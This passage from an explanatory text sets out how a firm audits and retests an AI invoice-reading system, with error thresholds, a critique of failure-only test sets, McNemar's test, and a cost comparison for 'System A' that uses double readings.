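The firm investigates if the audits find four or more errors among the 150 invoices checked in a quarter. At an error rate of 1 percent, this rule causes a false alarm in about 6 percent of quarters. If the rate rises to 4 percent, the firm has an 85 percent chance of noticing within a full quarter. Smaller increases can go unnoticed for longer, but a larger audit would find them sooner.

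Some changes call for action before the audit shows anything. Zhao separates changes to the system, to its use and to the way people judge its output, and each affects a different part of the evidence:

- After a change to the model, the prompt or the connected software, the firm repeats the second round with new invoices before it pays any more of them unchecked.
- If the share of poor scans doubles, overall accuracy falls, but the decision for each slice stays the same. The firm updates the weights and plans for 400 reviews instead of 200.
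- If the firm starts to receive a new kind of invoice, clerks check all of them until a test supports automation.
- If the firm changes its definition of a correct amount, for example by subtracting early-payment discounts, it marks the stored test results again.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for building company agents, recommends keeping every past failure in a permanent test set and requiring a new version to succeed on every one of several runs. This can catch old errors that return, but it does not measure accuracy, because the set contains only cases the system has failed, and it would get some of those right on a rerun even without an update. To compare two versions, the firm should run both on the same fresh invoices and apply McNemar's test to the invoices that only one version got right.

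### The same decision for System A

With System A, the first round finds no slice where accuracy stays low on fresh invoices. Accuracy is 90 percent on every kind, so reviewing any invoice is worth (0.998 − 0.9) × $200 = $19.60. The rule therefore sends all 1,000 invoices to the clerk, and buying the system would save the firm no reviews. The monthly cost is $4,400, including the errors that remain after review.

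A second reading changes this. As before, suppose that two wrong readings of an invoice always give the same amount.

| Two readings by System A | Invoices | Accuracy | Value of a review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount | 820 | 98.8% | $2.04 | Automate |
| Different amounts | 180 | 50% | $99.60 | Review |

The 50 percent accuracy applies to the first of the two amounts. The clerk now handles 180 invoices, about ten errors go unnoticed, and the monthly cost falls to about $2,800, plus the price of the extra readings.

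The expected error rate on the unchecked invoices is 1.2 percent, which is within the limit but closer to it than the rate on System C's clean printouts. The firm would therefore need a larger second round of testing to support that estimate. The two readings of each invoice would need to be as far apart in time as they would be in use, because a temporary fault can spoil both readings if they are taken together.
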